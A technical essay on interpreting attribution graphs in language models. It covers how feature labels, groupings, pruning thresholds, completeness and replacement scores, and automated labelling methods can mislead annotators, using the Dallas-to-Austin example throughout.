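Reading the passages that activate a feature does not always reveal what the feature represents. While studying how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers, Ameisen and colleagues thought one feature represented "the sum ends in 5", because sums ending in 5 followed it in the passages. It responded instead to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. They could find the mistake because they could run all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 and see when the feature was active. Nobody can list every text about Texas, so a similar mistake in the Dallas graph would be harder to catch.

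A label can also describe a feature's role in one graph rather than the feature itself. Lin reports that Neuronpedia's older labelling method described feature 5943 of layer 21 as a mix of locations, political words and code, while its newer method gives "cities". Hanna and colleagues put the same feature in the group "capital cities / say a capital city". If the feature promotes Chicago as readily as Austin, "cities" is the right label, and "capital" describes at most what the feature contributes to this answer. Copying the group's name to the feature's page would then spread a mistake to every other graph that contains the feature.

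**Shared role.** Ameisen and colleagues did not measure whether their groups were coherent, but left readers to judge. Their interventions don't settle the question either, because they usually change all the members of a group together. This shows the group's combined effect, but it could hide a member that has no effect or counteracts the others.

The Texas group in the Dallas link runs from layer 4 to layer 20. If its earliest feature responded to Dallas and not to Texas, the group would contain both ends of the first reasoning step, and the picture would hide the step it is supposed to show. An annotator can't rule this out from the group's name, but can check by reading the passages that activate that feature and suppressing it on its own.

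Node identifiers are sometimes enough to rule out an arrow in a proposed path. When Neuronpedia introduced steering on the graph page, Lin described the hypothesis roughly as Dallas → Texas → capital → Austin. In the link from Hanna and colleagues, the "capital" group is at position 4 and the Texas group is at position 9. Information in these models moves only from earlier positions to later ones, so the Texas features cannot activate the features on the word "capital". Lin's order is possible only if "capital" means the "say a capital city" features on "is". Even then, the Texas features could also affect the answer separately, as they do in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

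An arrow that passes this check may still be wrong about the original model, because the edge weights describe the local replacement model. To test how well the two models agree, Ameisen and colleagues took many pairs of features and compared the first feature's influence on the second in the graph with how the second changed when they switched off the first. The Spearman correlation, which measures how closely two rankings agree and is 1 when they are identical, was 0.72. That makes the graph a good guide to which connections to test first, but each arrow still needs its own test. They also held attention fixed, so these experiments can't detect effects that work by changing where the model attends.

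**Completeness.** Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the model's behaviour their hand-picked subgraphs explain. Such subgraphs often leave out parts that are necessary but dull, such as features for "this is a math problem". Omitting these makes sense in a diagram for readers, but nobody should take the subgraph as a full account of the answer. Coverage scores can estimate how much of a graph's influence an annotation leaves out, but they can't measure what is missing from the graph itself.

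This happened with a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly chose "B", the option for 1945. The graph traced the answer to features for tokens that follow "(b)", which was accurate but incomplete. It didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year, because that information affected the answer through attention. Ameisen and colleagues found the missing part, three "correct answer" features, only after further investigation. Interventions showed that these features were crucial.

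A feature missing from a graph may also matter because it is inactive. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that become inactive when a question mentions someone the model has information about. It answers a question about Michael Jordan partly because his name suppresses these features. By default, a graph shows only active features, so it omits them. Ameisen and colleagues had to compare prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin, to find them.

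**Generality.** The graph covers one prompt, so the claim that the model usually works this way needs evidence from other prompts. Hanna and colleagues repeated the analysis with Oakland in place of Dallas and found features for California. This is some evidence that the route through the state isn't specific to Dallas, but two cities are a small sample, and both are in large, famous states.

It is also unclear what should count as finding the same circuit again. Ameisen and colleagues point out that another prompt about Texas may activate a different subset of the Texas features. An annotator who looks for exactly the same six features could then reject a sound account, while one who accepts any state-related features could find the circuit almost everywhere. The claim is testable only if the annotator decides in advance which features would qualify. According to Hanna and colleagues, combining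 the circuits from many prompts into one account of a task is still an unsolved problem.

### How errors compound

Suppose that a circuit hypothesis relies on five labels, that each is right with probability 0.9, and that the errors are independent. The probability that all five are right is

$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59$$

The 0.9 is only an illustration. If each label for the 19 grouped features in the Dallas link had the same 0.9 chance of being right, the chance that all 19 were right would be about 14%. For a 90% chance that five labels are all right, each would need about a 98% chance of being right. This calculation covers only the first of the five claims. The grouping, the path or the claim of completeness can be wrong even if every label is right.

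The assumption of independence is doubtful, partly because the labels often come from the same source. Lin's team used one automatic method to write the default labels for layers 16 to 25 of the Gemma-2-2B transcoders, and eight of the 19 grouped features in the Dallas link are in those layers. The method's predecessor usually failed to detect when a feature predicted the next token, so it labeled the "say 8" feature "citation numbers". A flaw like this affects many labels at once. Lin suspects that the newer method may miss subtle patterns that run through longer texts, though he had not found an example.

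Labels also influence each other. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes label a feature partly by looking at the features connected to it, especially in the middle layers. If an annotator wrongly labels one feature "Texas", they may label its neighbours to match. The graph then looks more convincing because its labels fit together, but the annotator partly created that fit. An annotator who expects to find a Texas step in the Dallas graph is also more likely to label an ambiguous feature "Texas".

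If each of five labels has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all five are right is between 50% and 90%. It is 50% if no two labels are ever wrong together, 59% if errors are independent, and 90% if the labels are always right or wrong together. Errors with a common cause raise this chance but concentrate the mistakes in certain graphs. If each label has a 97.5% chance of being right in four graphs out of five and a 60% chance in the fifth, the average is still 90%, and all five labels are right in about 72% of graphs. But in the difficult graphs, all five are right only about 8% of the time. A labelling method with a good average could therefore be nearly useless on unfamiliar prompts, where researchers have the most to learn.

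Requiring every label to be right may be too strict, though. Ameisen and colleagues found they could see a lot of structure in their graphs even with imperfect labels. One wrong label among the six in the Texas group might change little. If each label is right with probability 0.9 and the errors are independent, all six are right only 53% of the time, but at least four are right 98% of the time. Large groups therefore protect well against independent errors but much less against shared ones. An annotator who misreads six similar features in the same way will get a group that looks coherent but has the wrong name.

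## Pruning a graph and measuring what is left out

Before anyone annotates an attribution graph, a program deletes most of its nodes and edges. Any claim that the annotation leaves out little of importance therefore depends partly on the program's settings. The usual method keeps the nodes with the most influence on the output, then removes some of the edges between them. It comes from Ameisen and colleagues, and Hanna and colleagues adopted it for circuit-tracer.

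### How the program ranks nodes

The program first takes the absolute value of every edge weight, so a node that suppresses the output counts as much as one that promotes it. It then divides the weight of each edge entering a node by the total for that node, so that the weights add up to 1. The invented "say Austin" feature from the first section received 2.0 from "Texas", 1.5 from "say a capital", 0.3 from an unexplained remainder and −0.8 from everything else. If "everything else" is a single node, the absolute values add up to 4.6, and "Texas" supplies 43% of the input. Ameisen and colleagues allow setting negative edges to zero instead, which would raise the share of "Texas" to 53%.

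These shares form a matrix $A$ with a row for each target and a column for each source. Multiplying $A$ by itself gives the strength of all two-step paths between each pair of nodes, the third power gives the three-step paths, and so on. The sum over paths of every length is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. No path in the graph loops back on itself, so the series ends after a finite number of terms, and a single matrix inverse gives the whole sum. A node's influence is its average entry in the rows of $B$ that belong to the outputs, weighted by the probability the model gives each output.

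A node's influence is the chance that a random walk backwards from the output passes through it. At each node, the walk moves to one of the inputs with a probability equal to that input's share.

Suppose the output gets 0.6 of its input from feature F1, 0.3 from F2 and 0.1 from F3, and F2 gets half of its input from F1. For simplicity, this example counts only features. F1 affects the output both directly and through F2, so its influence is $0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.75$.

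| Feature | Influence | Share of all influence | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.75 | 65% | 65% |
| F2 | 0.30 | 26% | 91% |
| F3 | 0.10 | 9% | 100% |

The influences add up to 1.15 because the path from F1 through F2 counts towards both features. The program sorts the nodes by influence and keeps the smallest set whose running total reaches the threshold. At a threshold of 0.8, the default in the library by Hanna and colleagues, it keeps F1 and F2 and removes F3.

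Reimplementing this from the pseudocode in the paper by Ameisen and colleagues would introduce two errors. The pseudocode keeps nodes only while the running total is at or below the threshold, so it would keep only F1, and it would keep nothing in a graph where one node had more than 80% of the influence. It also multiplies $B$ by the output weights in the wrong order. Because outputs have no outgoing edges, copying that line literally would give every node an influence of zero. The paper's text describes the calculation correctly.

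### Pruning the edges

After removing nodes, the program renormalises the remaining edges and scores each one by multiplying its share of the target's input by the target's influence. If the target is an output, the program multiplies by the output's probability instead. It then keeps the highest-scoring edges until they account for 98% of the total score.

In the example, the output now gets 0.67 of its input from F1 and 0.33 from F2. F2 still gets half of its input from F1 and half from prompt tokens. The three edges between these nodes therefore score 0.67, 0.33 and 0.17. If these were the only edges, a threshold of 0.98 would keep them all, but a threshold of 0.8 would delete the edge from F1 to F2. The graph would still show both features, but not that F1 activates F2. A missing edge in a pruned graph can therefore mean only that the effect was small.

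Ameisen and colleagues call their thresholds arbitrary. They chose them by hand to preserve important paths while keeping graphs small enough to read. These settings typically reduce the number of nodes by a factor of about 10 and the number of edges by a factor of about 500. The library's defaults are the same, 0.8 for nodes and 0.98 for edges, but the example in the paper by Hanna and colleagues uses 0.95 for edges.

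Some evidence supports ranking by influence. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues switched off each feature in turn and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. Influence predicted the size of the change better than the direct edge from the feature to the output, and both predicted it better than the feature's activation. They kept attention fixed here too, so the experiment did not test effects on attention.

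One can get a small graph by pruning or by training a transcoder with fewer active features. Lindsey and colleagues compared combinations of the two and found that relying entirely on either gives worse graphs for their size. They recommend training a transcoder to have about five to ten times as many active features as the finished graph should contain, then pruning the excess.

### Two scores for what remains

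A threshold of 0.8 doesn't mean that the pruned graph explains 80% of the output. Some of the influence comes from error nodes, and the threshold applies to a total that counts many paths more than once. Ameisen and colleagues therefore use two other measures.

The replacement score is the fraction of influence that starts at prompt tokens rather than error nodes. If $I_n$ is the influence of node $n$, then

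$$R = \frac{\sum_{\text{tokens}} I_n}{\sum_{\text{tokens}} I_n + \sum_{\text{errors}} I_n}$$

$R$ is the chance that the backward walk ends at a word of the prompt. The walk ends at any error node it reaches, since error nodes have no inputs.

The completeness score looks at one step at a time. For each feature and output $t$, let $e_t$ be the share of its input that comes from error nodes. Completeness is the average share that doesn't, weighted by influence:

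$$C = \frac{\sum_t I_t\,(1 - e_t)}{\sum_t I_t}$$

For an output, $I_t$ is again its probability.

In a hypothetical graph, a token activates F1, F1 activates F2, and F2 promotes the output. F1, F2 and the output each get 80% of their input from the previous node and 20% from an error node. Completeness is 0.80, but replacement is $0.8^3$, or about 0.51, because it counts only paths that avoid error nodes at all three steps. Ameisen and colleagues describe completeness as giving more partial credit.

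The gap also appears in real graphs. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", completeness was 0.80 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.78 with per-layer ones, while replacement was 0.61 and 0.37, respectively. The longer paths of per-layer transcoders probably explain much of this, since each step is another chance to reach an error node.

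To apply these scores to a pruned graph, Lindsey and colleagues add the output of each removed feature to the error node at the same layer and position. Pruned features then count as unexplained, as does whatever the transcoder missed. They add the outputs before taking absolute values, so removed features can cancel each other out. If one contributed 2.0 to a later node and another at the same place contributed −1.5, the error node's contribution to that later node rises by only 0.5.

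Ameisen and colleagues give figures for one acronym prompt at four node thresholds:

| Node threshold | Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

These numbers give no special reason to choose 0.8. Going from 55 nodes to 137 adds 13 points of completeness, which may justify the larger graph for a program that reads it but perhaps not for a person. Ameisen and colleagues use the scores to compare dictionaries and to flag prompts on which the method works badly, not as targets to optimise.

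### Scoring the human Dallas graph

Hand-picking a subgraph prunes the graph much more severely, and the same scores can apply if every node the annotator didn't pick counts as unexplained. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score their own diagrams this way. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) does so for the human-annotated Dallas graph on Neuronpedia. It defines a subgraph's completeness as the influence-weighted fraction of incoming edges that come from grouped features, and its replacement as the fraction of influence from prompt to output that flows through grouped features.

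Hanna and colleagues count 21 features in five named supernodes. They are probably describing the annotation they link to, which has 22 feature nodes but only 21 distinct features, because feature 15589 appears on two different words. That annotation has a completeness of 0.70 and a replacement score of 0.30.

The chosen features account for most of the input at a typical step, but only 30% of the influence from prompt to output passes entirely through them. The two figures are consistent because, as in the chain above, the fractions multiply across steps. Three steps at 0.70 each would give a replacement score of 0.34.

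The score of 0.30 means that 30% of the influence passes only through annotated nodes, not that the Texas explanation is 30% true. The other 70% passes at least once through something outside the annotation, which could be an error node, a dull feature such as one for the start of a sentence, or an important feature that the annotator overlooked. The unpruned graph's score would help to separate these cases, because it is roughly the highest score any selection of nodes could reach. If it were 0.35, the annotator would have left out very little that the transcoder could capture. If it were 0.80, a lot of the computation would be in the graph but outside the five groups. Birardi and Paulo don't give this figure for the human graph.

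Pinning more nodes generally raises both scores, regardless of what the nodes mean. Birardi and Paulo's automatic grouping for the same prompt reached 0.83 and 0.53 with 458 features. Comparing two annotations by their scores alone therefore favours the larger one.

The two scores are evidence about whether the graph is missing much of importance. They don't depend on the labels, so they can't show whether the annotator has understood what is in the graph.

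Ameisen and colleagues suggest making subgraph scores fairer by comparing a family of similar prompts and excluding the features that are active on all of them. For questions about state capitals, this would remove features for "this is a factual question", but it might also remove the "say a capital" features, which are part of the explanation.

### What the nodes cannot show

Even if every feature in the graph were labelled correctly, the error nodes and the computation they stand for would remain unexplained. These errors arise partly because dictionaries are too small to have a feature for everything a model represents. The largest dictionary that Ameisen and colleagues trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features and still left a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. For their 18-layer model, a dictionary of 10 million features left an error of 11.5%.

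Error nodes are visible and lower both scores, but the problem with frozen attention is harder to spot. In the "DAG" acronym example, the word "National" in the group's name has almost no influence on the output. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends. The edges, and therefore influence, don't include such effects, so the pruning algorithm treats the word's features as unimportant. An annotator who sees only the pruned graph may never learn that those features were active.

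A graph can score well while missing the main step. The explanation in the "Aunt Sally" graph goes back to a word of the prompt in one or two steps. So short a path has few places where an error node could appear, so the graph's replacement score could be high even though it leaves out why the model attended to that word. Ameisen and colleagues report that this limitation made their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases.

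### Adding attention to the graph

Ameisen and colleagues sketched a solution in the same paper. A transformer decides how much to attend from one position to another by computing a score from the two residual stream vectors. One of these, the query, comes from the position doing the attending, and the other, the key, comes from the position it attends to. Leaving aside scaling and normalisation, the score is

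$$s = x_q^{\top} W x_k$$

where $W$ is a fixed matrix for each attention head (an attention layer has several heads, each with its own pattern). If the query vector is a sum of feature directions $u_i$ with activations $a_i$, and the key vector is a sum of directions $v_j$ with activations $b_j$, the score splits into one term for each pair of features:

$$s = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j\, u_i^{\top} W v_j$$

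For "Aunt Sally", one would look for a large term that pairs a feature for "the current word is Aunt" with a feature for "the previous word was Aunt". That pair would explain why the model attended to "Sally".

The difficulty is the number of feature pairs, since a hundred active features at each of two positions give 10,000 terms for one head. Ameisen and colleagues also warned that looking at heads one at a time could mislead, because the interesting behaviour may be spread over several heads. They thought training sparse dictionaries for attention layers, or replacing the layers entirely, might make the problem manageable.

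Hanna and colleagues cite a 2025 extension by Kamath and others that adds sparse autoencoders for attention or for the residual stream. In August 2025, Lindsey and colleagues mentioned an extension that accounts for attention, but said nobody had reproduced it on open models yet.

The OpenMOSS extension, available on Neuronpedia since April 2026, uses what the group calls complete replacement models, which replace the attention layers as well as the MLPs with sparse features. Lin and colleagues explain that the attention features come from a method called Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention) and have their own pages on Neuronpedia. For a passage that activates a feature, the page shows the attention pattern behind the activation.

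This gives annotators something to label where they previously had only a frozen pattern. But the graph is still incomplete. Lorsa features are also an approximation, so whatever they fail to reproduce is likely to add to the error. And if the program ranks nodes by the arrows alone, pruning could still remove a feature whose only effect is to direct attention, because the reasons for attending appear beside the graph and not as arrows.

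The announcement gives no replacement or completeness scores for its Dallas graph. That graph is also for a different model than the human annotation, so comparing the two wouldn't isolate the effect of adding attention. The best test would be to compute graphs with and without attention features for the same model and prompt, and check whether annotators reach a different explanation.

### Different circuits from the same computation

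Suppose that F1 in the example with three features stands for "Dallas" and F2 for "Texas". One annotator sets the node threshold at 0.6. F1 alone has 65% of the influence, so the pruned graph contains one feature with an arrow straight to "Austin", and the annotator concludes that the model memorised the link. Another annotator uses 0.8, sees the Texas feature as well, and concludes that the model takes two steps and also uses a shortcut. Every arrow in both graphs is correct, but the first annotator wrongly assumed that the graph was complete.

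Published graphs differ by much more than this. Patel and colleagues kept 42 features for the Dallas prompt on Gemma-2-2B at their strict setting, while the graph that Birardi and Paulo started from had 1,182. The dictionaries may also differ, so pruning may not explain the whole difference.

The choice of output also affects the ranking. In the graph by Birardi and Paulo, the model gives "Austin" a probability of only 0.30. The other likely next tokens count in proportion to their own probabilities, so a feature can rank highly without contributing to "Austin". Hanna and colleagues let users trace a single token or the difference between two tokens instead. Tracing "Austin" minus "Houston", for instance, would rank features that promote any Texan city lower and those that promote capitals higher.

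Dictionary size can also change the result, because the program ranks each feature separately. Suppose a larger dictionary splits the Texas feature into six narrower ones, each with an influence of about 0.05. Their combined influence is the same as before, but each now ranks below F3, which has 0.10. At a threshold of 0.8, the program keeps F1, F3 and only two of the six. The graph would then understate the influence of Texas and include F3, which the smaller dictionary's graph left out. Annotators therefore have reason to look for related features among the pruned nodes before deciding that a concept plays little part.

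For long prompts, some features may be missing before pruning starts. One packaged version of circuit-tracer computes at most 7,500 feature nodes by default, whereas Hanna and colleagues' instructions in another copy of the tool set no limit. At a hundred active features per token, a prompt of about 75 tokens would reach the 7,500-node limit, but the Dallas prompt is far too short to do so.

Research on another kind of circuit suggests that the choice of edges deserves the same scrutiny. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) studies circuits made of whole model components rather than features, and estimates how much each edge helps with a task. For GPT-2 on a task of identifying which person a sentence refers to, 9.1% of edges scored positive in some of ten samples and negative in others. For Qwen-2.5 on multiple-choice questions, the figure was 6.5%. The paper proposes filtering out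 such edges before building the circuit. An attribution graph for one prompt doesn't have this sampling noise, since its edges are exact for that prompt. But an annotator making a claim about state capitals in general would face a similar problem, because an edge that helps in the Dallas graph might do the opposite in the Oakland graph.

The easiest check is to view the same graph at several thresholds and see whether the explanation changes. The interface has a control for this, but it can't restore nodes that the program removed before writing the graph file. Someone who suspects an important step is missing has to generate the graph again with a higher threshold. To do that for someone else's graph, they need the original settings, which the file may not contain because those fields are optional.

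## How reliable labels of single features are

Neuronpedia has more than 50 million features, too many to label by hand, so language models write most of the labels, a process called automated interpretation. One model, the explainer, writes a label from examples of a feature's behaviour, and another, the scorer, uses the label to predict that behaviour on other text. Annotators of attribution graphs usually start from these labels, so a wrong label can affect how they group features and explain the graph.

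### How a language model writes and scores a label

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) run ten million tokens of web text through a model and record where each feature is active. For each feature, they pick 40 passages of 32 tokens, mark the words on which the feature is active and ask Llama 3.1 70B to describe the pattern. In one example, the passages include "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back", and the label begins "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change".

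An explainer can also use the output tokens that the feature promotes most. In the notation of Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, a program finds them by computing

$$\mathbf{w} = W_U\,\text{LayerNorm}(\mathbf{v}_f)$$

where $\mathbf{v}_f$ is the feature's direction, LayerNorm is the model's final normalisation and $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the last vector into logits. The largest entries of $\mathbf{w}$ belong to the promoted tokens. If these were "Austin", "Sacramento" and "Albany", the explainer might write "say a capital".

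Of the common tests, detection takes the least compute. The scorer reads the label and decides whether the feature is active anywhere in each of a mixed set of passages. For the feature above, it should accept "We needed to go back to" and reject "frozen pizzas, snacks". If the feature is active in half the passages and the scorer sorts nine out of ten correctly, the label's accuracy is 0.9, while guessing would give 0.5. An accuracy of 0.9 doesn't mean that the label has a 90% chance of being right.

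Simulation, which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2023, is more demanding. The scorer predicts how active the feature is on every token, and the score is the correlation between its predictions and the real activations. Here is an invented example with two candidate labels for one feature:

| | She | left | Austin | for | Ohio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Predicted from "Texas" | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
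| Predicted from "places in the US" | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

"Texas" scores 0.94 and "places in the US" scores 0.49. Predicting 10 instead of 6 costs nothing, because correlation ignores scale.

Detection could easily miss the difference between these labels. If the inactive passages come from random text, few of them mention Ohio or any other American place, so a scorer could sort them correctly with either label. But the difference matters in the Dallas graph, where a feature for American places in general couldn't identify the state. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that scorers need better inactive passages. They still recommend detection for large jobs, partly because it's cheaper. They estimate scoring 100,000 features with Llama would cost $588 by detection and $18,700 by simulating one token at a time.

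### Neuronpedia's new method

Until June 2025, Neuronpedia's main labelling method followed OpenAI's 2023 work and relied on the tokens that activate a feature most. Its replacement, `np_max-act-logits`, also gives the explainer the tokens the feature promotes and a separate list of the tokens that come right after the top activating ones. If the explainer finds a pattern in that separate list, it answers "say" followed by the pattern. The explainer is also told to be brief. For feature 11060 of layer 21, the old method's description was 23 words long, and the new method's label is "sounds".

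Feature 5943 of layer 21 was labeled "cities" because all its top promoted tokens were cities. The explainer labeled feature 14110 of layer 20 "say 8" because the token after each activation peak was "8", although the feature's promoted tokens had nothing to do with that number. With the old method, even Claude 3.7 Sonnet had labeled this feature only "citation numbers".

The new labels are easier to read, but they don't show what kind of evidence they are based on. "Cities" describes what the feature promotes, but a reader could easily think it describes what the feature responds to. "Say 8" is based on what tends to come next in the passages, and the list of promoted tokens doesn't show that the feature directly raises the score of "8". The feature may raise it through later layers, or it may only be active where an 8 is likely, without raising its score. An annotator using this label to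 explain why a model answered "8" should first check the feature's outgoing edges or suppress the feature.

Lin admits that the new method is weak on subtle patterns in longer texts. This is probably because it favors brevity and uses lists of tokens instead of whole passages. His post supports the change with individual cases rather than scores for a random sample of labels, so it can't show how often the new method is better.

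### What a feature responds to and what it promotes

Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature that is active mainly on text about business and competition but promotes words about war. The text that activates it and the words it promotes each explain little alone, but together they suggest a feature for phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

They tested labels on both halves. For the input test, a language model writes five sentences that should activate the feature according to its label and five that shouldn't. The label passes if the first five activate the feature more on average than the other five. For the output test, they amplify the feature while the model writes some text, then do the same with two other features chosen at random. A judge model must pick the set of texts that matches the label, and guessing would be right a third of the time.

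Among existing Neuronpedia labels for sparse autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B's residual stream, about 57% passed the input test and 49% passed the output test. When the explainer saw both the activating passages and the tokens whose scores rose when the feature was amplified, the pass rates were 67% and 62%. At a 67% pass rate, five independent labels would all pass about one time in seven.

These rates are only a rough guide to the labels in today's graphs, because they predate Neuronpedia's new method and come from sparse autoencoders instead of transcoders. The input test can also fail a good label if none of the five sentences activates the feature. On the other hand, labels for features of MLP outputs, which are closer to what a transcoder produces, did considerably worse on the output test. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest this is because MLP layers change the residual stream only gradually,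 which makes their features harder to steer.

An annotator needs to know both what a feature responds to, which helps explain its incoming edges, and what it promotes, which helps explain its outgoing edges. If a label covers only what the feature responds to, the annotator has to guess why the feature affects the answer. The list of promoted tokens is less informative for features in early layers, which act mostly through later layers, so their outgoing edges are better evidence of what they do.

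The passages that activate a feature and the tokens it promotes often suggest different descriptions. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the two descriptions by hand for 100 features whose labels had passed both tests, and found them similar in 41% of cases. In 23%, the promoted tokens suggested a broader concept than the passages did. In another 23%, the two descriptions covered different but compatible aspects of the feature, and in 13% they had no clear relation.

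Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, found an even larger difference using an AI agent that tests and revises its own labels. The agent also writes near misses, which are sentences just outside the label's scope that should leave the feature inactive. This addresses the problem with random passages in detection. Of 250 features, 215 ended up with acceptable descriptions of both what activates them and what they promote. For 70.7% of these, the two descriptions expressed different concepts. One feature responds to tourism and promotes destinations such as Malibu and Kauai. Another responds to "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry".

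The exact percentage depends on what counts as a different concept rather than the same concept in other words. Liu and colleagues made that judgment with help from a language model and reviewed the results themselves, so other raters might get a different figure. The agent also uses about 760,000 tokens per feature. Labelling the 42 features that Patel and colleagues kept for the Dallas prompt would take about 32 million tokens, which may be feasible for one important graph but not for a whole dictionary. Scoring existing labels on both halves, as the evaluation framework in *FADE* (2025) does, takes less compute.

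### Agreement between people and models

Automated scores track human judgement, but imperfectly. Paulo and colleagues had people rate how well 81 labels fitted about 700 passages, on a scale from 1 to 4. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.59 for detection, 0.60 for simulation and 0.69 for fuzzing, a variant of detection in which the scorer judges whether the marked words in a passage are the right ones. Someone choosing between two labels with similar scores should therefore still read the passages.

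Language models agree with people more closely on yes-or-no judgements than on feature scores. In a user study reported in *C²R* (2026), three people repeated the labelling and judging on 30 features from Gemma-2-2B. GPT-5-mini matched 97.3% of their predictions about whether a feature would be active, but human and machine scores had a correlation of 0.74. A few disagreements can change a feature's score noticeably even when most passages are easy to judge.

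People don't agree perfectly with each other either. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) used a task without labels, in which the evaluator picks out the passage that doesn't belong with a feature's other passages. Across 40 features, two people's accuracy scores had a correlation of 0.87, while Claude Sonnet's scores had a correlation of 0.86 with one person's and 0.69 with the other's. These figures are rough because each feature had only three to five prompts, but they suggest that replacing the model with a person wouldn't remove all the disagreement.

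Human labels can also fail to distinguish one feature from another, a weakness that accuracy scores don't measure. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) analysed 722 features that researchers had labelled by hand for an earlier project. The researchers had used only 235 different labels, averaging about three words each, and had called 101 of the features "plural nouns". Each label might be accurate, but two nodes called "plural nouns" in a graph could still have different functions.

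### Scoring the same label twice

Anyone with access to the model and its dictionary can rescore a label, but they may get a different score. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored features of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, while changing one part of the procedure at a time. They measured consistency with the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features. It is 1 if every feature keeps its score and around 0 if the differences between features don't carry over from one run to the next. Each cell gives Pythia first and Apertus second.

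| What changed between runs | Detection | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of activating passages | 0.18, 0.07 | −0.02, −0.05 |
| Source of the text | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.03, 0.16 |
| Model that wrote the label | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.57, 0.44 |
| Wording of the label | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.86, 0.93 |

Rewording a label barely changed its score, but drawing new passages changed which features scored well. On Pythia, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four sources of text, even though the scores of individual features rose and fell. An annotator who rejects a label because of one low score may therefore be reacting to an unlucky sample of passages.

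Some of this instability may be less serious than it looks. If most features have similar scores, small changes can reorder them and lower the intraclass correlation. A feature for computer code should also score differently on Wikipedia than on GitHub. But van der Ben and colleagues also found poor consistency between two general collections of web text, which feature specialisation doesn't easily explain. They recommend scoring with several random draws and reporting how much the results vary. Their experiments cover one layer of each model and a single scorer, so the values may differ for other layers or scorers.

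Fuzzing was unreliable under every change, including rewording, although it matched human ratings better than the other measures in the study by Paulo and colleagues. A measure can match human ratings reasonably well in one sample and still be too noisy to rank individual features, so using more than one seems safer.

### High scores on random models

A label can also score well without revealing anything the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of these models with random weights. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance in some versions, and used the original weights from before training in another. As a control, they gave the trained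 model a new random vector each time a word appeared, so that no word had a consistent representation.

For each autoencoder, Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 features and scored the labels, mainly by fuzzing. In the larger models, the trained and random versions scored similarly, while the control scored near chance. Detection gave similar results, so the finding doesn't depend only on fuzzing, which is a noisy measure.

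This is probably because a random network still passes on information about which word it received. The same word tends to produce similar vectors, so an autoencoder can find a feature that is active on "Dallas", and "Dallas" is then an accurate label. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of the trained models, while features in the random models tended to stay tied to one or a few tokens, a difference that label scores did not reflect.

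However, Anthropic researchers found in 2023 that label scores did distinguish trained models from random ones when the models had a single layer. Heap and colleagues also saw lower scores for random models when the models were small. A 2024 study of chess found that sparse autoencoders recovered considerably more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that language differs from chess because many concepts in language are rare and correspond closely to particular words. They argue that a high average score can't show that a trained model's features are meaningful, but they don't claim that the features are meaningless.

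Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, extended the argument from the model to the dictionary. They kept the language model trained but forced each decoder direction to stay close to a random starting point. The labels' detection accuracy averaged 0.88, compared with 0.90 for a normal dictionary. The restricted dictionary could still learn a lot, however, because its directions could move by up to 37 degrees in a space of 2,304 dimensions and its encoder was unconstrained. When they fixed the encoder at random values instead, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. Learning therefore matters, but the usual score can't confirm that a dictionary has found the units the model uses. They did not test transcoders, so the size of the effect in attribution graphs is unknown.

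In the Dallas graph, a high score for a feature labelled "Dallas" is weak evidence of reasoning, since a random model could have such a feature too. A feature that responds to Dallas, Houston and "the Lone Star State" would be much better evidence, because those words have little in common apart from what the model has learned about Texas. Annotators can check for this by counting the different words that activate the feature in its passages.

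### When a correct label misleads

A label for a single feature has broader support than the name of a group in a graph. It is based on many texts rather than one prompt, and other people can score it on new passages. The "Texas" group in the Dallas graph reflects one annotator's judgement about one sentence. Even so, *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), a critique of Anthropic's work on features, cites a 2024 suggestion that automated labels should count only as hypotheses about what features represent.

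A feature in a graph may be only weakly active, which can make its label less reliable. Paulo and colleagues found that labels written from the most activating passages describe those passages well but fit weaker activations less well. The 2023 paper *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* reported significantly lower scores on randomly chosen text than on a mix that included the top passages. Writing labels from passages across the whole range of activations helps, but it can make them too vague to be useful.

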